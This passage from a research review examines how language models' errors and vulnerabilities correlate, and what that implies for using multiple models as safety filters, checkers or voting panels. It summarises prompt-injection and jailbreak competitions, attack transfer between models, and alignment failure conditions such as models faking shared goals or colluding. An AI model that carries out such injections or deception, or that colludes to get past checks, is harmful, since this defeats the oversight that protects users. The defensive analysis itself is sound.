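The evidence has weakened since then. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score as more similar by accident. Representing each input with more numbers raises some similarity scores even between unrelated networks, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. After the researchers corrected for both effects, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared, but networks still agreed on which inputs were near neighbours.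 *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures of overall arrangement and of near neighbours also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between the two results is hard to interpret.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned the agreement on neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so an image of a car might have had few other cars as possible neighbours. In that set, an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. When the researchers searched among 15 million pairs instead, the figure fell to 0.8%. The models still agreed on broad categories, but not on the finer arrangement within them.

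These criticisms mostly concern agreement between text and images, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the set grew. The criticisms therefore offer little reassurance to someone choosing a second language model as a checker. But models with similar representations do not necessarily make the same mistakes. If networks were converging on an accurate picture of reality, they would agree more because they were right more often. The hypothesis could explain shared wrong answers only if the networks were converging on something false, such as a common misconception in their training text.

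### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Developers also share methods for making models safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether seven of these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They worked by argument, not experiment, and considered seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or to accept weaker models
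- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment)
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- models behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations

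The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share almost all of their failure conditions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses and the training strengthens what they prefer. Dung and Mai judge that this can fail under five of the seven conditions, all except cost and collusion. A second technique replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles, and a third trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. Both can fail under the same five conditions and under collusion. On a fault tree, each of the five would be a single event that could make all three techniques fail at once.

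Other combinations look better in theory, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to share human goals, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering does not depend on judges or honest opponents, as debate does. In Dung and Mai's table, only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both methods. However, nobody had yet shown that debate works for training a leading model.

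The analysis mostly records suspicions rather than measurements. It counts a condition if that condition gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, so two techniques can share a condition without failing on the same inputs or equally often. Some verdicts are also unsettled. For example, the table lists no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but the text names both as risks. There is at least one real case of the pattern, though. Goel and colleagues cite research on unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse, but it turned out to work in much the same way.

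### Training models to fail differently

If shared training causes shared failures, developers could try to train a checker that fails on different inputs. Goel and colleagues describe making a model less similar to others without harming its capabilities as "a challenging open problem". Solving it would also help researchers test causes, because they could change a model's similarity directly and observe the effects.

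Repeating the pretraining is the simplest option in principle. In Chang and colleagues' study, it lowered the correlation of failure rates on jailbreaks from 0.984 to 0.811, and there is no obvious reason to expect a second run on the same data to be less accurate on average. But it requires a lot of computing power. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each run of a model with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours of processor time, and leading models need far more. It is unknown whether a new run would also make models' errors on factual questions less correlated.

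Developers who want accuracy have a reason to train a model on the outputs of another that makes different errors, even though this can make the two models' errors more alike. In Goel and colleagues' experiment with small teacher models, students gained the most on tasks where their errors had differed most from the teacher's. On average, training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. But the students also picked up some of the teachers' mistakes, so this training may improve a student while making it a less independent check on its teacher.

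For a safety filter, it could be worth giving up a lot of accuracy to get more independence. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% of harmful outputs get past both. If the second filter is replaced with one whose error correlation with the first is 0.1, the formula for two checkers shows that the replacement could miss 32% of harmful outputs and the pair would still let through 4.6%. This assumes that either filter can block an output alone and that the weaker one doesn't block many more harmless outputs. In a panel that decides by majority, a member that is wrong so often could do more harm than good.

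## Attacks that work on several models

Error correlations usually describe inputs that were not chosen to cause errors. But an attacker who wants to get harmful material past three filters can search for an input that all three miss, and keep searching after each failure. The protection the filters provide then depends on whether such an input exists and how long it takes to find.

Three independent filters that each miss 1 in 10 harmful outputs together miss 1 in 1,000. If harmful outputs arise by accident, 1 in 1,000 of them reaches users. But an attacker who makes 1,000 unrelated attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse whatever worked. Independent filters still slow the attacker, who needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three, compared with 10 for a single filter. Correlation removes most of that benefit. Under the Beta distribution with an error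 correlation of 0.4, 2.8% of harmful outputs get past all three filters, and the attacker needs about 35 attempts on average.

Software can also search for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models so that OpenAI can fix them before wide release. An attacker with a similar tool would not have to write each attempt by hand.

Repeated attempts on one model also tend to fail together, which helps the defender. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, measured this for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads during a task and meant to divert it from what its user wants. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63%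 with 100. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. Presumably some of the attacker's goals were much harder to reach than others, and trying again helped less with those.

### From pictures to chatbots

An attack transfers if someone develops it against one model and it also works on another. Researchers first noticed this in software that recognises images. A slight change to a picture can make such a program name the wrong object, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) recounts that changes designed for one program often fooled others. One explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that programs trained on similar data share a weakness because they learn similar "non-robust" features. These are patterns that help predict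 what a picture shows but that a small change can reverse.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found a comparable weakness in language models. Adding a short string of apparent nonsense to the end of a harmful request could make a model comply. Some of the strings they generated also worked on models that had not been used to find them.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe this transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict, especially for models with heavy safety training. They cite two papers from 2024 with negative results. One, by Meade and colleagues, is titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. In the other, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that would jailbreak one vision-language model, which reads pictures as well as text, and then work on others. They reported failures to find them.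 Such images may still exist, but these results mean that an attacker who has broken one model can't count on the same attack working on the others.

How often an attack transfers also depends on the kind of attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, reports that the most transferable kind it compared succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. Attacks can also transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models and found that the suffixes for a version of Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on a version of Qwen 2.5 than the Qwen suffixes did on Llama.

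### The 2026 prompt-injection competition

The same asymmetry appeared on a much larger scale when members of the public attacked AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants planted instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that the agents would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its reply to the user concealed this.

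The participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including some against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards these rates, and against Gemini in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by selecting 2,679 of the successful attacks and running each one once on all 13 models and two others. Success rates on other models depended heavily on which model the attacks had first succeeded on.

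| Model that the attacks first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | not a transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Qwen was the weakest target in this test, with 53% of all the attacks succeeding on it, although attacks had succeeded more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro during the competition. None of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government centre that helped with the analysis, likewise concludes that attacks carried over from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way round.

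Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit something basic in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks. In support, they found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

The participants' behaviour may have made transfer look more common than it is. They could see an attack succeed on one model and adapt it for others, so some attacks may be in the collection only because they worked on several models. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes, and the four templates with the widest reach each came from a single person. There were only 44 attacks on Opus to test.

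Running each attack only once has the opposite effect. Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had first beaten, though a persistent attacker could try again. Repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time, so a transfer rate of 44–81% may be close to the rate at which the same attacks would work on Opus a second time.

The success rates probably overstate the danger to deployed agents in one respect, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually can't. But participants had this advantage against every model, so it doesn't obviously explain why attacks transferred mainly in one direction.

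### The same 630 attacks on every model

The TRAP benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of attacks, which avoids the problem of participants reusing them. In *It's a TRAP!*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) had six models perform 18 everyday tasks on copies of sites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined each task with 35 prompt injections, making 630 cases, and counted an injection as successful if the model clicked on something that led to the attacker's site. The injections worked on GPT-5 in 13% of cases and on DeepSeek-R1 in 43%, with the other four models in between.

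Attacks again transferred more often from some models than from others. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on any given other model, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Some of this difference arises because more of the attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-5. Of the 630 attacks, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, 80 worked on GPT-5 and 71 worked on both. Those 71 are 89% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 but only 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. If the two models had failed independently, these rates would have been about 43% and 13%. The actual rates are both about twice as high, which is evidence that the models share weaknesses.

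A weak target also explains some of the transfer in the competition, but not all of it. About half of all the attacks worked on Qwen, regardless of their origin. But the attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time, while the average attack in the collection worked on Gemini 3 Pro only 16% of the time.

### What a second model adds

TRAP reports transfer rates in enough detail to show how many attacks would get through if two models had to fail. The table pairs GPT-5, which failed in 80 cases on its own, with each of the other models.

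| Second model | Cases in which it failed | Cases in which GPT-5 failed too | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 13 |

Adding Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 would have stopped 8 of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5. An operator who assumed the models' errors were independent would have expected it to stop 64. Adding GPT-5 to Claude would have cut the failures from 128 to 72, and adding it to DeepSeek-R1 would have cut them from 273 to 71. Either pair would have done only slightly better than GPT-5 alone, so replacing Claude or DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-5 would have brought nearly the same benefit as adding GPT-5.

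The error correlation is a poor indicator of this. By the formula for two checkers with different miss rates, it is 0.66 for GPT-5 and Claude but only 0.35 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 would have caught 9 of GPT-5's 80 failures. The correlation is low mainly because DeepSeek-R1 also failed in many cases where GPT-5 did not, and those extra failures don't help it catch GPT-5's. An operator adding a second checker would learn more from the share of the first one's failures that the second catches.

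Some of the overlap occurs because some attacks work better on all models. The injections used either buttons or links, and buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 113 of Claude's 128. If half of the cases used buttons and the two models failed independently within each form, they would have failed together about 28 times, compared with 16 if they had failed independently across all cases. They actually failed together 72 times, though other differences between the attacks could explain more of the gap. The reason for the overlap matters little to an attacker, who is searching for attacks that work on every model.

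Llama 4 Maverick withstood 21 of the 80 attacks, which makes it appear to be the best partner for GPT-5, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Across all six models, agents ran out of steps in 639 of the 3,780 runs after meeting the injected text. An agent that gets stuck before it clicks counts as having resisted, although it may not have recognised any danger. Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once, but success rates differed by less than 3% across three runs of a sample of 120 tasks.

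The competition suggests similar limits for stronger models. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts to beat Claude Opus 4.5 once. If 44–81% of the attacks that beat it also beat a second model, the attacker needs roughly 250 to 450 attempts to beat both. If the models failed independently, even a second model as weak as Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise the number to more than 2,300. These figures are rough because they combine success rates from the competition with single reruns of a small selection of attacks.

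Conversely, adding Opus to Qwen would have stopped every attack in the selection that had first beaten Qwen. That would be excellent protection against an attacker who had practised only on Qwen. But an attacker who knew about Opus would start with Opus, and an attack that beat it would have a good chance of beating Qwen too.

All these calculations use hijacked agents as stand-ins for checkers, but an agent fails by obeying a planted instruction, while a checker fails by judging the instruction or the resulting action to be harmless. To beat both, one piece of text would have to cause both failures. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their usual filters, so the competition doesn't show how often attackers could do this. Attackers also may not know which checker a company uses, or may not see its verdicts. A real agent and checker could therefore be harder to beat than these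 pairs of agents, particularly if the checker works differently from the agent. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to take. Fixed limits like these don't depend on a second model being harder to fool.

### Strength is not the same as capability

An operator needs to know which model in a pair is harder to attack, because that model provides most of the protection. General ability is a poor guide to this. In an earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports only a weak relationship between a model's score on difficult science questions and how often attacks transferred to it. GPT-4.5 was much larger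 than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

The 2026 competition gave a similar result. More capable models had somewhat lower attack success rates (correlation −0.31), but with only 13 models this could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks better, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

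The 2025 competition also showed that attacks that had beaten strong models (o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) transferred especially well, and that weaker models (o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) were especially vulnerable to attacks that had worked on other models. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by Zou about this work, gives the overall share of attacks that transfer between models as 15–50%. Models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses. A second model from the same family is therefore a doubtful choice for checking, even when it is strong.

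### Why some attacks carry over

Angell and colleagues tried to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will also work on another, using the jailbreak's strength on the first model and the similarity of the two models. They gave 20 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model. Another model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it provided. A prompt's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counted as successful if its highest score was at least 0.5.

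They measured similarity on 10,000 harmless requests, so that the models' refusals would not affect it. Like Huh and colleagues, they compared which inputs were near neighbours in each model. They linked each request to its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, then divided the number of links the two models shared by the number that appeared in either.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was never a poor predictor for very similar models, and the relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Strong jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. Choosing a dissimilar checker may therefore help, but does not guarantee that it will withstand the same attacks.

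Similar models might share attacks for some other reason, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher from another family, using only the teacher's responses to harmless requests. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In one of three experiments, Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models then shared about 59 of a request's 100 nearest neighbours, up from about 44.

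In all three experiments, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, whether they came from the existing collection or were new attacks that the researchers developed against the student. The student had seen none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests, so models can come to share more vulnerabilities even when their shared training data looks harmless. Training another student on a third model's responses would help show whether the effect depends on imitating this particular teacher.

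The result is another reason to avoid a checker that learned from the model it checks. Keeping a model's parameters secret also may not be enough to protect it, because an outsider who can collect its ordinary responses could train a stand-in on them and study that instead. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers need safeguards outside the model as well as better safety training.

Ball and colleagues looked for a more specific mechanism. Models have an internal direction associated with refusal, a pattern of activity that makes them refuse when researchers add it and comply more often when researchers remove it. Suffixes that moved a model's activity further away from refusal were more likely to transfer. Requests that produced less of this activity before a suffix was added were also easier to jailbreak. How similar two requests were in meaning predicted transfer only weakly. If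 different models organise refusal in similar ways, one attack could weaken it in all of them. But the four models they studied had at most 13 billion parameters, and two of them, Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023.

### Models of 2026

Newer models still differ greatly in how well they resist attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 24 models from a contest in November 2026. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The published rates don't show whether the same attacks worked on several models.

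The ranking of models by resistance to attack can also change quickly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results from July in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra. Four months later, a newer Terra model was the hardest to break in Gray Swan's contest. The two tests are not directly comparable, but an operator who relied on the July results could easily be wrong by the end of the year about which model in a pair was providing most of the protection.

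The chance that an attack beats both models depends heavily on how often attacks transfer between them, which is missing from the July figures. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two failed independently, about 1 attack in 16,000 would beat both. If every attack that beat Opus 5 also beat Sol, 1 in 500 would beat both, the same rate as for Opus 5 alone. At the transfer rates of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, between 1 in 600 and 1 in 1,100 would beat both.

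## Tests of models that vote on answers

People usually poll several models to get a better answer than one model would give. A simpler method, called self-consistency, is to ask one model the same question many times and take its most common answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared the two methods and found that using different models helped a great deal on some mathematics problems and little elsewhere.

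### Four models and twelve solutions

Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once, without seeing Qwen's solutions or one another's. The panel chose the Qwen solution whose final answer most of these three models had reached, and Qwen's most common answer broke ties.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the panel chose a right solution to 17. Qwen's most common answer was right for 11. All twelve solutions to each of the other 13 problems were wrong, so no way of choosing among them could have done better. The table gives the results for six sets of questions, including GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. The last column comes from a separate test in which all four models answered directly.

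| Questions | Qwen's most common answer | Panel's choice | At least one of the twelve right | All four models gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench mathematics (674) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
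| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

The gain on GPQA is small enough to be due to chance. The gain on AIME 2024 is real, but part of it probably came from adding models that are better at math. When the four models answered directly, their vote was right on 70% of the problems, and leaving out either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%. In a fairer comparison, Liu sampled each of the four models repeatedly and averaged the results, so that single-model and mixed panels had equally accurate members. Four different models still beat four samples of one model by 12.5 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points, depending on panel size.

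Sampling one model more often did not close the gap. With 32 samples, Qwen reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples of one model and 0.47 between models from different families. By the Kish formula, 32 samples of one model are equivalent to 1.45 independent votes, and four models from different families to 1.66. Varying the instructions doesn't seem to help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt, on another mathematics competition, to make the voters' errors less alike by assigning them different strategies, such as working backwards.

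### Predicting the result of a vote

Liu also derived a formula for how often such a panel will be right. It needs the members' average accuracy, their error correlation, and a number s, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the particular wrong answer that other models also tend to give. Questions vary in difficulty according to the Beta distribution, as in the earlier calculation for ten checkers, so the chance that all M members are wrong is the same product of fractions. Multiplying it by the chance that they all land on the same wrong answer gives

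chance of a unanimous wrong answer = chance that all M are wrong × s^M

If four models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, all four are wrong on 2.0% of questions. They all give the same wrong answer on 0.12% of questions if s is 0.5, and on 1.3% if s is 0.9.

Liu calculates the panel's accuracy in a similar way. For each possible number of correct models, Liu finds the chance that no wrong answer gets more votes than the right one, and adds up the results. When only one of four models is correct, the right answer is not outvoted if at most one of the other three gives the common wrong answer. This happens half the time when s is 0.5 but only 3% of the time when s is 0.9.

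Where several wrong answers are tempting, Liu replaces s with the share of wrong responses that go to each one. With this change, the predictions missed the panel's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across seven sets of questions. The largest miss was on AIME 2025, where the formula predicted 53% and the panel scored 43%. The formula counts every tie as a win for the right answer, which may be why its predictions were too high on the hardest problems. Using the formula also requires measuring its inputs on questions with known answers, and Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough.

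Liu describes the rate of unanimous wrong answers as near zero in mathematics, but the measured rate was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. The 60 AIME problems are also too few to rule out a true rate of several per cent.

The GPQA figure, on the other hand, is probably too high. It is based on six questions, and Liu found that on two of them the models were right but wrote the answer in a different form from the key. On a third, they gave an energy per mole where the key had the same quantity per gram. At least one of the others looks like a real shared mistake. All four models calculated that a particle in an accelerator makes 2,500 revolutions, but the answer in the key is 3,536.

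The 14% on MMLU-Pro is harder to trust because the panel answered only 46% of these questions correctly, while Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured 85% for one of the panel's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a sample of the same benchmark. The way Liu posed or marked the questions probably turned many right answers into wrong ones. Liu instead attributes the 14% to the ten answer options, which force wrong answers to coincide.

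### Why fixed options are harder for a panel

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. Models that make different mistakes usually reach different numbers, so the correct answer can win with two votes out of four. A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong answers, and if one of them is tempting, most of the models that make a mistake can choose it.

This seems to have happened in the Colombian law test, where agreement on wrong options was 87%. Manrique and colleagues found that a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the 305 questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of 15 with their average accuracy would have been right on about 98%.

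Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group had the knowledge to answer them but voting could not extract it. The figure doesn't support this, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

Chen's results also show this effect of luck. When Chen gave models GPQA questions without the answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions, a higher rate than with the options. A model that doesn't know the answer can still guess the right letter, and in a large group at least one model usually will. Removing the options therefore makes joint failures more common, though it also makes the wrong answers more varied. That variety helps a vote only on questions that some of the models can solve.

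Unequal accuracy among the models also handicapped the vote in the Colombian test. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini, but each model's vote counted the same. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from access to legal sources, not from consensus. But they tried only one kind of vote. A panel of the four strongest models, or one that gave those four more weight, might have done better.

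### What to compare a panel with

The Colombian vote was less accurate than Gemini but beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was only 74.6%. The vote would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model to trust, but someone with test results for each model should have used Gemini alone and avoided paying for the other 14. Liu's comparison with repeated sampling instead concerns how to allocate a fixed number of calls when one model is already in use.

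The harshest test of a panel is to compare it with its best member. This is slightly unfair to the panel if researchers choose that member by its score on the same questions, but panels often fall short by more than this unfairness could explain. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. In a programming test, Liu's panel got 90.9% of problems right, while its best member got 93.3%.

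Chen tried to beat the best model by predicting which model to trust on each question. Among 15 leading models, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate on a mixture of question sets, at 92.3%. Picking a correct model whenever there was one would have given 96.7%. The best of Chen's four methods recovered 9% of the possible gain, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one method, GPT-5-mini read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and chose the same model every time.

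Voting cannot produce a correct answer when every model is wrong. Chen found that all 67 models in a group that included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%). A one-factor statistical model like that of Turkmen and colleagues, fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models, predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1%. Chen concludes that pairwise correlations do not reveal failures common to the whole group.

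That is possible in principle, as the four ways of spreading a 10% miss rate showed, but the marking may partly explain this result. In Liu's test, Qwen by itself found a right answer to all but 7 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, so it must have solved at least 10 of Chen's 17 by Liu's marking. A marker as strict as the one in the physics tests, which rejected a right answer because of how it was written, would produce the kind of excess that Chen found.

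### When the answers are estimates

Free-form answers don't help if they scatter around the wrong value. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this with rough numerical estimates, which a panel can average instead of counting votes. Averaging thirty estimates from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's estimates had been as likely to be too high as too low on every question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

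Averaging cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low, but a model that overestimated a quantity once usually overestimated it again. All 15 models also tended to overestimate quantities below around 2 million and underestimate those above it, although this pattern explained only about a sixth of the repeated error.

A panel of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of five copies of each member. But it was not detectably better than a team of copies of its best member, and none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among the five-model mixtures, a panel's error closely followed the average error of its members (a correlation of 0.98) and was only weakly related to how correlated its members' errors were. The models had at most 72 billion parameters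 and could not reason at length before answering. Stronger models might make errors that are less fixed.

### Choosing members by the information they add

A panel needs members that are both strong and different, and Turkmen and colleagues propose a way to trade one against the other. They add models one at a time. At each step, they choose the model whose answers most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the truth, given the answers of the models already on the panel:

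information added = uncertainty before the new answer − uncertainty after it

In a test on true-or-false statements from medical exams, the first two models chosen were GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate) and GPT-4.1 (82.2%). To choose a third, software groups statements with known answers by how the first two models responded. Suppose each of the two is right half the time when they disagree. Their answers then leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the truth, the same as a coin toss. A third model that always sides with GPT-4.1 removes none of this uncertainty, however accurate it is on other statements. A model that is right on 70% of the disputed statements, whether they are true or false, reduces the uncertainty to 0.88 bits, a gain of 0.12. The software also calculates the gain for statements where the first two agree, then averages the results, weighted by how common each case is.

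In the actual data, this procedure chose Qwen3-235B, which ranked fifth in accuracy at 77.4%. Ranking by accuracy would have chosen four OpenAI models first, and their latent correlations with one another were about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different developers. A rule that only discouraged repeated answers gave too little weight to accuracy, and its third choice was GPT-4.1-nano, at 66.8%.

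The gain was small. Five models chosen for information were wrong on 16.3% of the medical statements, compared with 17.0% for five chosen for accuracy and about 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone. The better panel used five times as many calls as GPT-5-chat to remove about 1 in 25 of its errors. On general exam questions, six models chosen for information were wrong on 14.1% and GPT-4.1 alone on about 15%. When Turkmen and colleagues used all 13 models, the error rose to 17.1%. They attribute this to their method of combining votes, which relies on having seen each pattern of answers before. Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns, many of which are rare or missing in the labelled data.

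The method needs thousands of questions with known answers and so far works only on questions with two possible answers. An operator with that much labelled data already knows which single model is best and can check whether a panel is worth the extra cost.

### Several models writing the same program

Programs are free-form answers too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. They had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each write the missile-interceptor program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests.

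On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the excess, because one program failed 10,469 times and its failures would have overlapped with many others by chance. Without that program, only about 31 joint failures would be expected, and there would still be at least 419.

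Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, and many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, which gives 210 possible pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different coding tools.

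Ron and colleagues then formed every possible panel of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a panel, which they take as strong evidence that voting is useful. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one very faulty program, since the other 47 averaged 173 failures. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of panels. The panels that failed averaged about 416 failures each, so voting gave almost no protection against the circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests ever failed, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

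Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a broader study of ordinary programming problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected solutions to 224 contest problems from 12 models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and kept only programs that passed three basic tests. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain they calculated for independent failures. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, and switching programming languages made only a small one.

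Their calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from hard tests rather than from the models themselves. The programs did coincide more on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs. Here too, the best model was hard to beat. Votes among three programs from the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.97, while single programs by GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.98.

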